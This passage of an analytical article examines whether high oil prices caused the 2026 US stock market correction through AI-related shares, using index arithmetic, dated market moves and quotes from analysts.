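A few very large companies can therefore outweigh hundreds of smaller ones. On 4 December the index was down 1.5% an hour before trading ended, although more of its stocks had risen than fallen, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). On 30 October Intel's shares fell 28.6% and Nvidia's only 4.2%, but Nvidia pulled the index down further, so its weight in the index must have been more than 6.8 times Intel's.

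The four companies could hardly cause a correction by themselves, because they would have to lose more than half of their value to take 10% off the index. Otto's last step also requires their suppliers to fall, and probably much of the rest of the market. If the suppliers make up 15% of the index and lose 30% of their value, while the four companies lose 10%, together they take 6.3% off the index. All the other companies would still have to fall by about 5.5% on average to bring the total to 10%.

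Suppliers are vulnerable because their revenue comes from the four companies' capital spending. If Microsoft cancels $1 of orders for Nvidia chips, Nvidia saves perhaps 25 cents on making them. It still has to pay its engineers, so its profit falls by about 75 cents, or 62 cents after tax. Some of the 25 cents would have gone to TSMC and the memory makers, which lose profit too. Builders and makers of power equipment usually earn much less on each dollar of sales, so they lose less profit when an order is cancelled.

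The effect on Nvidia's share price depends on whether investors expect Microsoft to place the order later. If Microsoft buys the chips a year later, Nvidia's shareholders lose a year's return on 62 cents of profit, or about 6 cents. But if investors think Nvidia will lose that dollar of sales every year, and they value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, its market value falls by about $15.50.

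A $90 billion cut would have been about 14% of the $635 billion that the four companies planned in March. If every supplier earned Nvidia's margin, delaying that much spending by a year would reduce the suppliers' value by about $5 billion, and cutting it permanently would reduce it by about $1.4 trillion. Both figures are too high because most suppliers have lower margins. Since a delay would reduce value far less than a permanent cut, a postponement like the one in Otto's Houston note could cause a correction only if investors took it for the start of a long decline in spending.

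### Spring and summer

The war unsettled the stock market at first. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, was above 30 in March. But the S&P 500 did not enter a correction that month. Its last one before November was in March 2025, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

Shares then rose through the worst of the spring oil shock. Brent reached $126 on 30 April, but the S&P 500 had only two losing weeks between the end of March and the middle of July, according to *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* (Choe, 2026). By 29 June the index was up 8.7% for the year.

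Technology shares did worse in June, even though oil was getting cheaper. The index had at least one day that month as bad as 30 October. In *AI stocks are in an 'air pocket'*, Edwards (2026) quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, complaining that investors were treating Microsoft and Meta like shares "that cannot be owned". Brent cost $74 a barrel that morning, so high oil prices were not the obvious reason.

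On 17 July, oil prices and AI shares moved as Otto's argument would suggest. Renewed fighting pushed up oil prices, and the S&P 500 fell 1%, days after coming within 0.5% of its record. But Choe mainly reported worries that AI shares had become too expensive and that demand for chips might not last. The Chinese developer Moonshot had also released a powerful new model, Kimi K3. A cheap competitor could reduce demand for chips if it let customers do the same work with less computing. Taiwan's main index fell 6.5% that day, while European indexes, which contain fewer technology companies, moved less.

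Oil had a clearer effect on 11 September. American shares recovered much of that week's losses after oil prices eased, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026).

### The October results

Investors' reactions to the October results did not fit Otto's argument well. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after the company said it had burned through more cash in the summer than in the spring. Alphabet had left its 2026 budget unchanged but still expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Investors probably sold because of the cost of its existing plans and the prospect of larger ones.

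Amazon had also kept its budget at about $220 billion. Its shares fell 1.4% on 30 October, after it reported a lower profit than analysts expected. Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). Earlier that week, Meta's shares fell nearly 2% when it announced its $95 billion share offering, Edwards reported.

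The whole market fell on 30 October. The S&P 500 lost 1.8%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, lost 2.9%. The Nasdaq 100, made up of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost more than $1 trillion in market value that day. That is more than the four companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the fall partly to the size of AI spending and the companies' shrinking free cash flow. Intel's weak profit forecast also contributed. Intel blamed the market for personal computers, so its forecast was not direct evidence that data centre spending was slowing. AI may still have contributed to Intel's trouble, because data centre demand had made the chips in ordinary computers more expensive.

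Shares in companies that supply data centres fell much further than shares in the companies that pay for them. An index of chipmakers lost 7.2%, while Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each lost about 1.5%, according to 陈 (2026), *惨烈！英特尔狂泻近29%*. Sandisk, which makes memory, fell 13.5% although its profits had beaten expectations. The neocloud CoreWeave lost 37% of its value over the month as investors looked more closely at its debt. 陈 also mentions the approaching midterm elections and the end of the month as reasons for some investors to take profits.

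Otto had expected investors to sell after the companies cut their spending. On 30 October, investors sold while the companies were still spending heavily, partly because of that spending.

A spending cut might have helped the four companies' own shares. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day after it announced weak results and plans for higher spending. They rose 23% on 2 February 2023, the day after Meta lowered its planned spending. Meta had also announced a $40 billion share buyback and a sales forecast above analysts' expectations, so the lower budget does not explain the whole rise.

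Chipmakers, by contrast, would lose sales if their customers cut back. On 30 October, the Associated Press reported concerns that high interest rates could slow data centre construction. Some investors were therefore worried about a spending cut, as Otto was, and sold before it happened. Oil had helped to raise those interest rates, so this part of the October fall comes closest to her argument.

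### The correction in November

In the first week of November, the S&P 500 had its worst week since April 2025 and its fourth losing week in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*). It recovered quickly, closing at 7,562 on 13 November, almost the same as on 30 October (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close mixed*).

Nearly all the correction came in the following week, when the index lost more than 8%. It fell 3.7% on Friday 20 November alone. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% and lost all its gains for the year, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout*. Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD each fell roughly 12% to 14%, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026).

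Otto had warned of a correction "in all equity markets", and the fall spread. The main indexes in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea lost between 5% and 6% that Friday. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen 1.9% by the close and was in a correction too. It had been up at midday, which led the analyst Luke Lango to think that "money is leaving tech, not the market".

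| Date | S&P 500 that day | Below its October record | Brent | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | −1.1% | 2% | rising | doubts about AI shares |
| 30 October | −1.8% | 3% | $113 | Amazon's and Intel's results |
| 20 November | −3.7% | 12% | about $93 three days earlier | Anthropic's shares fall 9% |
| 27 November | +1.6% | 7% | $91 | investors buy back AI shares |
| 4 December | −1.5% | 7% | $92 | OpenAI misses its revenue target |

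The first row comes from The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026).

Associated Press' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) lists among the causes of the correction investors' doubts that AI would earn enough to justify share prices and their worries about how much the industry was borrowing as interest rates rose. Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November as chief executive of Nvidia, the largest chip designer, also hurt that company's shares.

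The elections on 3 November had also made tighter regulation of AI more likely. Democrats had promised to crack down on the industry, and the winning candidates for governor in Texas and Georgia had vowed to stop the construction of new data centres. Energy probably did affect share prices in this case, because anger about electricity bills contributed to public opposition to data centres, and politicians who block construction could reduce suppliers' sales even if the price of oil did not change.

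The S&P 500 rebounded by 5.6% in the last week of November, its best week since April 2025, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). On 4 December it closed at 7,297, almost unchanged from a week earlier.

Stocks fell that Friday after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. At the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months before and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, partly because of reports that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

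OpenAI also accounts for almost a third of Microsoft's backlog. If OpenAI could not pay, the four companies' budgets and share prices might fall, but the cause would be weak AI revenue.

### Tech bulls and oil bears

In late October Edwards described the market as a fight between "tech bulls", who expect share prices to rise, and "oil bears", who expect them to fall. He said the bulls were barely winning. Brent had just reached $117, and European shares fell in early trading on 27 October. South Korean shares rose 3%, and most American technology shares had risen the day before, after Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public.

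The oil bears made essentially the same argument as Otto. Some forecasters also saw the war as one of several dangers. At the end of June, David Laut of Kerux Financial predicted a correction of 10% to 20%, citing high share prices, geopolitical uncertainty and thin summer trading. A correction of that size did come, but not until the autumn.

Ives, who has long been enthusiastic about technology shares, thought technology companies were in an "air pocket" of six to 12 months, during which they had to pay for data centres before the revenue arrived. He expected investors to forget their doubts once businesses and consumers used AI much more widely. His argument assumes that the revenue will come.

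The two sides disagreed about whether a weaker economy would reduce demand for AI. Companies may keep buying AI in a downturn if they use it to save money, in which case oil matters little, but they may stop when profits fall if they treat it as an experiment. The economy kept growing through the third quarter of 2026, so there has not yet been a downturn to test this.

Many investors worried that AI itself was a bubble. Savita Subramanian and Victoria Roloff of Bank of America told clients in October that investors feared an AI bust even though company profits were strong. At the time, technology shares were heading for their worst month relative to the S&P 500 since January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors. Fear of a bubble fits the autumn's pattern better than fear of oil does, because it can explain why technology shares kept falling after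 oil became cheaper.

Most of the strategists Lichtenberg quoted expected the correction to pass. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade attributed it mainly to sentiment, since the economy was in good shape. But E*Trade's research shows that the S&P 500 first closed at least 10% below a record 14 times since 1983, and five of those declines led to a bear market, a fall of 20% or more.

### Why a shared date does not prove a cause

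On 30 October oil rose 2.4% and technology shares fell. Many other things happened that day, including Intel's forecast and Amazon's results, so the timing alone does not show that the rise in oil caused the fall in shares. Similarly, the S&P 500's seven-day losing streak in November began on the day Huang resigned, but that does not prove his resignation caused it.

The largest losses on 30 October were among chipmakers, which spend little on oil. Walmart rose 1.9%, and nearly as many S&P 500 companies rose as fell. If oil had been the main problem, chipmakers should have done relatively well, while shops and other companies that depend on consumers' spare cash should have suffered.

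Higher oil prices normally raise bond yields, but the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.98% to 4.93% that day as investors moved money from shares into safer assets.

The clearest counterexample is 4 December, when oil fell 1.4% and the technology companies in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8%. Even this does not prove that oil was harmless, because oil can fall when traders expect a weaker economy, which is bad for shares too. Employers had just reported a surprise fall in jobs. However, Xinhua attributed the cheaper oil to rising American supplies, and most shares outside technology held up well.

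A proper test would use hundreds of trading days and separate news about oil supply from news about demand. It would also have to allow for delays, because expensive oil in September and October could have raised inflation, then interest rates, and only later reduced what investors would pay for shares.

Higher interest rates caused by oil do not explain well why investors began to sell in October and panicked in November. The ten-year yield was above 5.3% in early October, around the time the S&P 500 reached its record, and had fallen to 4.93% by 30 October. Interest rates were probably a little lower during the worst of the selling in November than they had been at the record. By raising interest rates, oil may still have kept share prices lower than they would otherwise have been.
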